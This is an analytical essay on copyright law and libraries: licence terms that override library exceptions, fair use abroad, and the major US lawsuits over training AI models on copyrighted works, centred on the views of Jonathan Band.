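First sale also requires the library to own its copy, and libraries now license much of what they offer. US libraries spend more than 75% of their acquisition budgets on licences for digital material, according to Band (2025) in *Protecting Library Exceptions Against Contract Override*, an article he wrote in a personal capacity. The licences often forbid copying that the Copyright Act would allow, a practice known as contract override.

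Suppose a university library licenses a database of 200,000 medical articles, and a researcher wants to download them all and have a program count how often papers on a certain drug mention a side effect. Nobody outside the project will read the copies, so under the reasoning in *HathiTrust* the copying is probably fair use. But the licence forbids text mining. If the researcher goes ahead, the publisher can sue the library for breach of contract or cut off the whole campus's access, even though it may have no copyright claim. CNI (2024), a coalition of universities and libraries concerned with digital information, warns that such a term can apply even to material that copyright does not protect.

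The library could try to negotiate a clause that preserves fair use, such as those in model licences, or it could pay for permission. Vendors may charge tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for this kind of access, according to the University of California Office of Scholarly Communication (2024).

The American University Washington College of Law's *Right to Research Series on Copyright Exceptions Looks at User Rights* (2023) reports that Band warned in an October 2023 interview that exceptions "will become meaningless" if nobody stops publishers from overriding them by licence. He wants Congress to make such licence terms unenforceable against libraries and similar institutions. Section 108, which preserved fair use for HathiTrust, also preserves any contractual obligations that a library accepted when it obtained a work. Band reads this narrowly, as a rule for donors who give a library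 their papers on condition that nobody copies them. He also suggests that fair use may still prevail over a contract, because Congress put the rule only in section 108. But he admits there is no clear case law on the point, and *Davidson*, in which a court enforced a ban on reverse engineering, is not encouraging.

Publishers answer that libraries are free to negotiate or refuse licences. In 2008 a government-sponsored group of librarians and publishers agreed that negotiated terms should prevail over the library exceptions, but split over take-it-or-leave-it licences. The publishers said state courts could already strike down an unconscionable term, so copyright law did not need to change. In 2017 the Copyright Office proposed a compromise for preservation copies, under which a library that broke a non-negotiable term would not infringe copyright but could still be liable for breach of contract.

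Band replies that libraries have very little bargaining power. An astrophysicist who needs the leading journal can't use another one instead, because other journals contain different articles. A library that relied on the unconscionability defence would have to break the licence first and hope that the publisher didn't end its access. This is a good answer for essential journals under standard terms, but a weaker one where a library has bargained, perhaps accepting a ban on text mining in return for a lower price. Singapore's law reflects this difference by allowing a contract to restrict most copyright exceptions only if the parties negotiated it individually and its terms are fair and reasonable. It gives libraries even stronger protection, except for copies they supply to other libraries or to individuals.

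More than 30 countries now prevent contracts from overriding copyright exceptions for libraries, and Band says there are no reports of harm to publishers. His best example is Britain, which has had such rules since 2014 and is home to several large publishers. Elsewhere in Europe most of the library rules are only a few years old, and a lack of complaints doesn't show whether publishers raised their prices to compensate. Band also points out that the Library of Congress has a regulation against giving up its copyright exceptions in any licence, and that no publisher is known to have refused to deal with it. But few other libraries are such important customers. Bills to limit the use of contracts to override copyright exceptions failed in Congress in 1997 and 2002.

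### The Marrakesh Treaty and fair use abroad

*HathiTrust* protected accessible copies only under US law. A charity that had made a braille textbook in one country often could not lawfully send it to a blind student in another, so several charities might have to convert the same book. The Marrakesh Treaty, which members of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted in 2013, requires countries that join to let approved non-profit bodies make accessible copies and exchange them across borders. As a concession to publishers, a country may limit the exception to books not already on sale in a suitable format. The European Union's 2017 directive on the treaty also prevents contracts from overriding the exception, the protection Band wants for American libraries.

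Band also wants more countries to adopt fair use. Many countries that follow British law have "fair dealing", which traditionally permits copying only for listed purposes such as research or criticism. Fair use is open-ended, so courts can apply it to purposes nobody foresaw. In *The Fair Use/Fair Dealing Handbook*, Band and Jonathan Gerafi count more than 40 countries with one or the other, home to over a third of the world's population. They conclude that there is no basis for preventing wider adoption. The count is weak support for that conclusion because it includes countries with closed lists, which may have chosen them to avoid an open rule.

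Nigeria recently replaced its closed list of exceptions with an open provision modelled on the American one. Band argues that this should end claims that open exceptions damage creative industries, because Nigeria produces more copyrighted material than any other African country. The change shows that a country with a large creative industry was willing to take the risk, but evidence about the effects will take years to appear.

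Opponents also worry that fair use would be uncertain in a country new to it, because its courts would have few decisions of their own to draw on when applying the four factors, while American judges have many. This objection gets some support from Band's admission in *Kirtsaeng* that he could not predict how a court would treat something as ordinary as library lending.

In South Africa the dispute became a matter of trade policy. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represents US copyright industries, asked the US government to withdraw South Africa's trade preferences, arguing that a copyright bill that included fair use would not protect intellectual property adequately. The US Trade Representative also raised concerns, and in June 2020 President Cyril Ramaphosa sent the bill back to parliament after holding it for more than 18 months. Band thought it inconsistent for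 the United States to oppose fair use abroad when its own Supreme Court treats it as a safeguard for free speech. He also cited Michele Woods, a senior copyright official at the World Intellectual Property Organization, whose comments on a draft of the bill he thought refuted the industry's main argument. But Woods was giving a personal opinion, not the organisation's interpretation of the treaties.

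## Copyright and AI training

To train an AI model, developers first copy entire works, often millions of them. Software then finds patterns in the copies, such as which words tend to follow which, and records them as numbers. The finished model uses those numbers to produce new text or images. Band argues that this copying is generally fair use, for much the same reason that courts allowed Accolade to copy Sega's code and Google to copy library books.

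Band made an early version of the argument in a post about Israel. In December 2022 the Israeli Ministry of Justice concluded that training AI on copyrighted works is likely to be fair use under Israeli law (law.co.il, *Israeli Ministry of Justice Opines on Fair Use of Copyrighted Content*, 2022). Israel modelled its fair use provision on the American one, and the ministry relied on US decisions such as *Authors Guild v. Google*. But a company can't use the opinion to defend training on a single author's works in order to compete with that author, and the opinion doesn't cover what a trained system produces.

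Band wrote on the Disruptive Competition Project blog that the ministry was right to call its conclusion consistent with other countries' law, though he acknowledged the details differ. Some of his examples are much narrower than the ministry's conclusion. Britain's exception covered only non-commercial research. The US Register of Copyrights had said that text and data mining was likely fair use for university researchers who kept the copies secure and viewed them only to check results.

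In February 2023 Judy Ruttenberg of the ARL interviewed Band about whether an AI can be an author and whether scraping works for AI is fair use under existing case law, according to UWM's *Ethical AI and Librarianship* (2025). That July the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) published principles that answered both questions. The LCA (2023) held that ingestion, meaning copying works into a collection used to train a model, "generally is a fair use". It argued that no single work contributes more than a trivial amount to a model built from tens of millions of them, so paying for ingestion is "neither appropriate nor feasible". It also wanted Congress to leave the Copyright Act alone and to deal with lost jobs through measures such as retraining. Band was the LCA's counsel and has made several of the same points, but that does not prove he drafted the principles, which name no author.

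An accompanying post, the Library Copyright Alliance's *US Copyright Act Can Address AI without Amendment*, went further and called ingestion "an established fair use", citing *HathiTrust* and the Google case. This overstated the law in 2023, because those decisions concerned searching and analysing books, and no court had yet ruled on a model that generates text. In October 2025 the Alliance's *Statement on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* repeated that existing law is adequate. According to *Research Library Collections and AI*, the statement also says that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

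### Three separate questions

Band thinks press coverage of AI and copyright confuses readers by shifting between different issues. *Handling Academic Copyright and AI Research Questions as the Law Develops* (Band and Vollmer, 2024), from a March 2024 conference, separates three of them: whether ingesting works infringes copyright, whether the output infringes copyright, and whether anyone can own copyright in the output.

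Band based his view of the ingestion of works for AI training on cases about plagiarism detection software, image search and Google Books. In each, a company had copied whole works without permission, and the courts found no infringement. Band explained that computers can't work without copying, so judges don't worry much about copies inside the machine as long as no expression comes out. This slightly oversimplifies the cases, since Google's snippets did show expression and were allowed only because they were a poor substitute for the book. Band's rule therefore depends partly on whether the output replaces the original, which is harder to decide for a chatbot than for a search engine.

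Band conceded two weak points. Generative systems produce expression, even if it differs from the expression that went in. Some models also memorise passages and reproduce them, although a model is supposed to contain only patterns. He thought developers might soon solve the memorisation problem. Until they do, rightsholders can argue that some of the copied material appears in the output.

Band also thought that opt-outs might influence American courts. A website can carry an instruction telling automated crawlers to stay away. For years, a publisher that used it to withhold training data also disappeared from search results. By 2024 Google and Microsoft let sites refuse AI training and still appear in search. European law permits text and data mining for commercial purposes unless the rightsholder opts out, and Band expected companies that operate in Europe to honor opt-outs worldwide.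 An American judge might then count a publisher's failure to opt out against it. This makes some sense for a newspaper with its own website, but a novelist can't put such an instruction on a pirated copy that someone else has posted.

To decide whether an AI system's output infringes copyright, Band would apply the ordinary test of whether it is substantially similar to protected expression in a work the system had access to. He thought a user whose prompts produced a copy would clearly be liable, but found the provider's liability harder to judge. *Cox* has since made it more difficult to hold a provider liable for its users' infringement, although it does not settle whether an AI company is itself doing the copying. In EDUCAUSE's *AI and Copyright*, Band expected companies to use filters to block images of characters such as Superman.

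US copyright law protects only human creativity. Band noted that the Copyright Office was refusing to protect images made by prompts alone, however many prompts the user wrote. He added that a person who then reworked the image enough might get some protection.

### Whether the older cases apply

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a copyright lawyer, argued in a 2025 article that the earlier fair use cases do not cover generative AI. Like Band, Charlesworth has clients with a stake in the answer. Charlesworth was counsel on a March 2026 brief for AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild (2026), which represent publishers and authors. The Copyright Alliance (2026) took the same position in the OpenAI litigation and tried to distinguish the Google Books, image search, reverse engineering and *Google v. Oracle* decisions one by one. It also argued that *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) had undermined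 the fair use rulings that AI companies cite. In that case the Supreme Court held that new expression does not by itself make a use transformative if the use serves much the same purpose as the original.

The new cases differ from the old ones in the purpose of the copying. Accolade copied code to find an interface that copyright does not protect, and Google copied books to help people find them, but AI developers copy novels partly so that their models can write fiction. Band's description of training, in which the software separates patterns and relationships from the works it analyses, suggests a possible answer. If those patterns are things nobody can own, such as grammar, facts and common plot devices, then copying a novel to extract them resembles what Accolade did.

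The first two rulings on large language models supported Band on this point. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Anthropic's Claude models, and Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025 (Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs, 2025). Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors had brought over Meta's Llama models. Both judges found the training highly transformative, as Yuanxiao Xu of Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad fair use, explained at an Association of Research Libraries webinar that July. Neither case was about text the models had produced, so neither tested Band's concession about memorised passages. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues in an amicus brief that courts should look at what a model produces under realistic conditions. A passage that only a very contrived prompt can extract would then presumably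 count for little.

The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule on AI training, sided with the copyright owner, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. Ross Intelligence used material derived from the headnotes to train a competing search tool, which answered users' legal questions with existing court opinions and did not generate new text. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled that the training was not fair use, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2025) reported.

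The Library Copyright Alliance joined four other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Internet Archive, in a September 2025 brief asking the Third Circuit to reverse the ruling against Ross. The alliance's notice of the brief doesn't identify who drafted it. The court affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for misapplying merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

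The result fits poorly with Band's reading of the older cases. If judges ignored copies inside the machine whenever the output contained none of the copied expression, Ross should have had a better chance than OpenAI. But Ross trained on one company's work to compete with that company, which is close to the situation the Israeli ministry had excluded. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, drew a broader lesson on behalf of rightsholders. However, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A general chatbot also does not compete with any one of its millions of sources as directly as Ross competed with Westlaw.

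### Market dilution

Under the theory of market dilution, sales that human authors lose to books produced with AI count against fair use. For example, a model trained on thousands of romance novels can help people produce new ones very quickly. The new novels may not copy anyone's sentences, and so not infringe copyright, but readers may buy them instead of novels by human authors, whose work the developer may have needed to make the model good at romance.

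The theory has some basis in the statute, because the fourth factor does not require the market harm to come from a copy. The Copyright Office endorsed it in a 2025 report on AI training. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, quotes the report's finding that training in many cases "threatens significant potential harm" to the market for copyrighted works. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria spent about ten pages on dilution, although the authors had not raised it in their pleadings. He accepted that the theory was new but, according to Mass Law Blog, wrote that no earlier case had involved a use both as transformative and as capable of diluting the market. The authors still lost because they had no proof of the harm.

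Alsup rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz*, and at the webinar Band agreed with him. In Band's view, copyright is supposed to encourage competition from works that are not substantially similar to existing ones, and the theory would treat that competition as harm. The *Sega* court had reasoned similarly about rival football games. Band also doubted that anyone could prove the damage. Chhabria had accepted that famous authors would probably keep their readers and that unknown authors were most at risk, and Band called the harm to unknown authors "completely speculative". He said the government could fund new writers if they need help, though he found it hard to imagine the current administration doing so.

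Existing law supports Band, since it has never let an author stop others from writing in the same genre. Chhabria answered that AI is also without precedent. Accolade offered a handful of games, while a model can produce an almost unlimited number of books. Writing for Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) replies that a rule made for AI would not apply only to AI. At the webinar, Xu wondered whether a judge would see dilution in public libraries if someone invented them today.

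Proof is a problem for both sides. Chhabria wanted to compare the actual market with one in which developers had not trained language models on copyrighted books. Xu pointed out that a developer might have to build a second model, trained only on public domain works, to show the difference. The authors' evidence has also run into trouble. Albanese (2026) reported in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs* that in October 2026 the judge in the OpenAI litigation struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones. OpenAI had accused the study's author of hiding a funding conflict, which the author denies, and the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike it. We can therefore learn little from the episode about whether the displacement is real.

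### Shadow libraries

Anthropic bought and scanned some of its books, but it also downloaded about seven million from shadow libraries, websites that offer books without the rightsholders' permission. Alsup approved of training on the purchased books. He refused to rule before trial that Anthropic could keep the pirated books, including some it might never use for training, in a permanent central library. Meta had also used shadow libraries, through a file-sharing system that uploaded books to other people.

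Alsup then let the three authors represent the copyright owners of the pirated books that had an ISBN or Amazon catalogue number and a timely US copyright registration, roughly 480,000 works. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, so Anthropic could have owed billions of dollars. Dave Hansen, the head of Authors Alliance, objected at the webinar that two nonfiction writers and a thriller writer could not speak for so many others, including academics who rely on fair use for their own research. On August 7, 2025, the LCA, Authors Alliance and two other groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to appeal the class certification. The LCA's notice does not name Band as the drafter of this brief either. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025).

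Band told the webinar that commercial firms, and universities working with them, should stay away from shadow libraries because the legal risk is high. He thought that non-commercial researchers who could not afford to buy or license the books might fare better. The first fair use factor favours non-commercial research, but no court has accepted this argument for pirated training data, and a tight budget is not normally a defence to copying. The Copyright Alliance says that the knowing use of pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Sag treats the source as one consideration under the fourth factor, not as a use to be judged separately. Band suggested that Google may have avoided the problem because it already had the scans from Google Books.

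### Payment and licensing

Clifford Lynch, who headed the Coalition for Networked Information, warned in the EDUCAUSE video that academic lawyers were analysing fair use without understanding that people who make their living from creative work are "absolutely furious". Much of that anger is about money. Band answers that licensing will continue however the fair use cases turn out. He expected the courts to take ten years or more to settle the law, so a company with enough money has good reason to pay a few publishers now. AI companies also want to quote their sources in answers, which permission to train does not cover.

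This is more reassuring for *The New York Times* than for most authors. Band said that a developer doesn't need a deal with everyone and might be satisfied with a few newspapers or other publishers, so a novelist with few readers would probably get nothing.

Licensing may also weaken the case for fair use. The Copyright Office said that the fourth factor will disfavour fair use "where licensing options exist or are likely to be feasible", so each new deal gives rightsholders more evidence of a market that unlicensed copying harms. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument, holding that authors are not entitled to a market in licences for a transformative use. Sag adds that companies buy some licences to get access to material or to avoid or end lawsuits, so those licences do not prove that a wider market for training rights exists. Band's two reasons for expecting deals fit Sag's explanation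 fairly well.

Band did not expect Congress to settle the matter. He called the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, introduced in July 2025, completely unrealistic because it was so broad that nobody could build generative AI under it. He thought bills requiring developers to record and disclose their training data would leave AI development to companies as rich as Google and Meta. He also did not think supporters of fair use could write it into law for AI, because they would need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats would refuse to give President Trump a win. That left the matter to the courts, which Band trusts on copyright.

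The licences that university libraries sign are a further obstacle for researchers. *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, but Fair Use Prevails* (Klosek and Teremi, 2025) compares the new restrictions on AI with those that libraries complained about more than twenty years ago. At the 2024 talk Timothy Vollmer, of the University of California, Berkeley's library, described a publisher's draft clause that banned any use of its products with an AI tool. For instance, such a clause in a licence for films would have stopped a Berkeley professor from training software to spot guns in them. Vollmer thought publishers mainly feared leaks and competing products, and also wanted to sell their own AI tools. He proposed clauses that let researchers use their own tools but forbid competing products and keep the material out of public chatbots. He said some publishers turned out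 not to have intended a total ban. Band pointed out that EU law already stops contracts from overriding its text mining exception for non-commercial research, but not the exception that commercial developers use.

### The OpenAI litigation

The largest pending litigation over AI training is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing more than a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild and *The New York Times* filed the best known in 2023. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs accuse the companies of pirating books, training on them and trading them with each other "as currency". OpenAI and Microsoft reply that their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), a ruling for the *Times*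 could badly damage the AI industry's business models, while publishers could lose control over their content if the companies win.

Band had predicted at the webinar that the Trump administration's support for fair use would influence judges, and that none of them would want to be responsible for destroying the industry. On September 1 the Justice Department filed a statement citing the United States' strong interest in a competitive AI industry (United States, 2026). According to Sag's summary, it urged Stein to treat training as highly transformative and to consider any infringing outputs separately. Band made much the same separation in 2024. The government's support does not guarantee a win, since Oracle had that support against Google in the Supreme Court and lost.

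Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6. Of the 52 received by the October 30 deadline, Albanese counted 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral. The American Library Association and the ARL, the two members of the LCA, supported OpenAI and Microsoft, apparently in a joint brief with the Consumer Technology Association. The CCIA also supported them, alongside the trade groups NetChoice and TechNet. It is unclear whether Band worked on either brief. The last scheduled briefs were due on November 6, and Stein had yet to set a date for oral argument.
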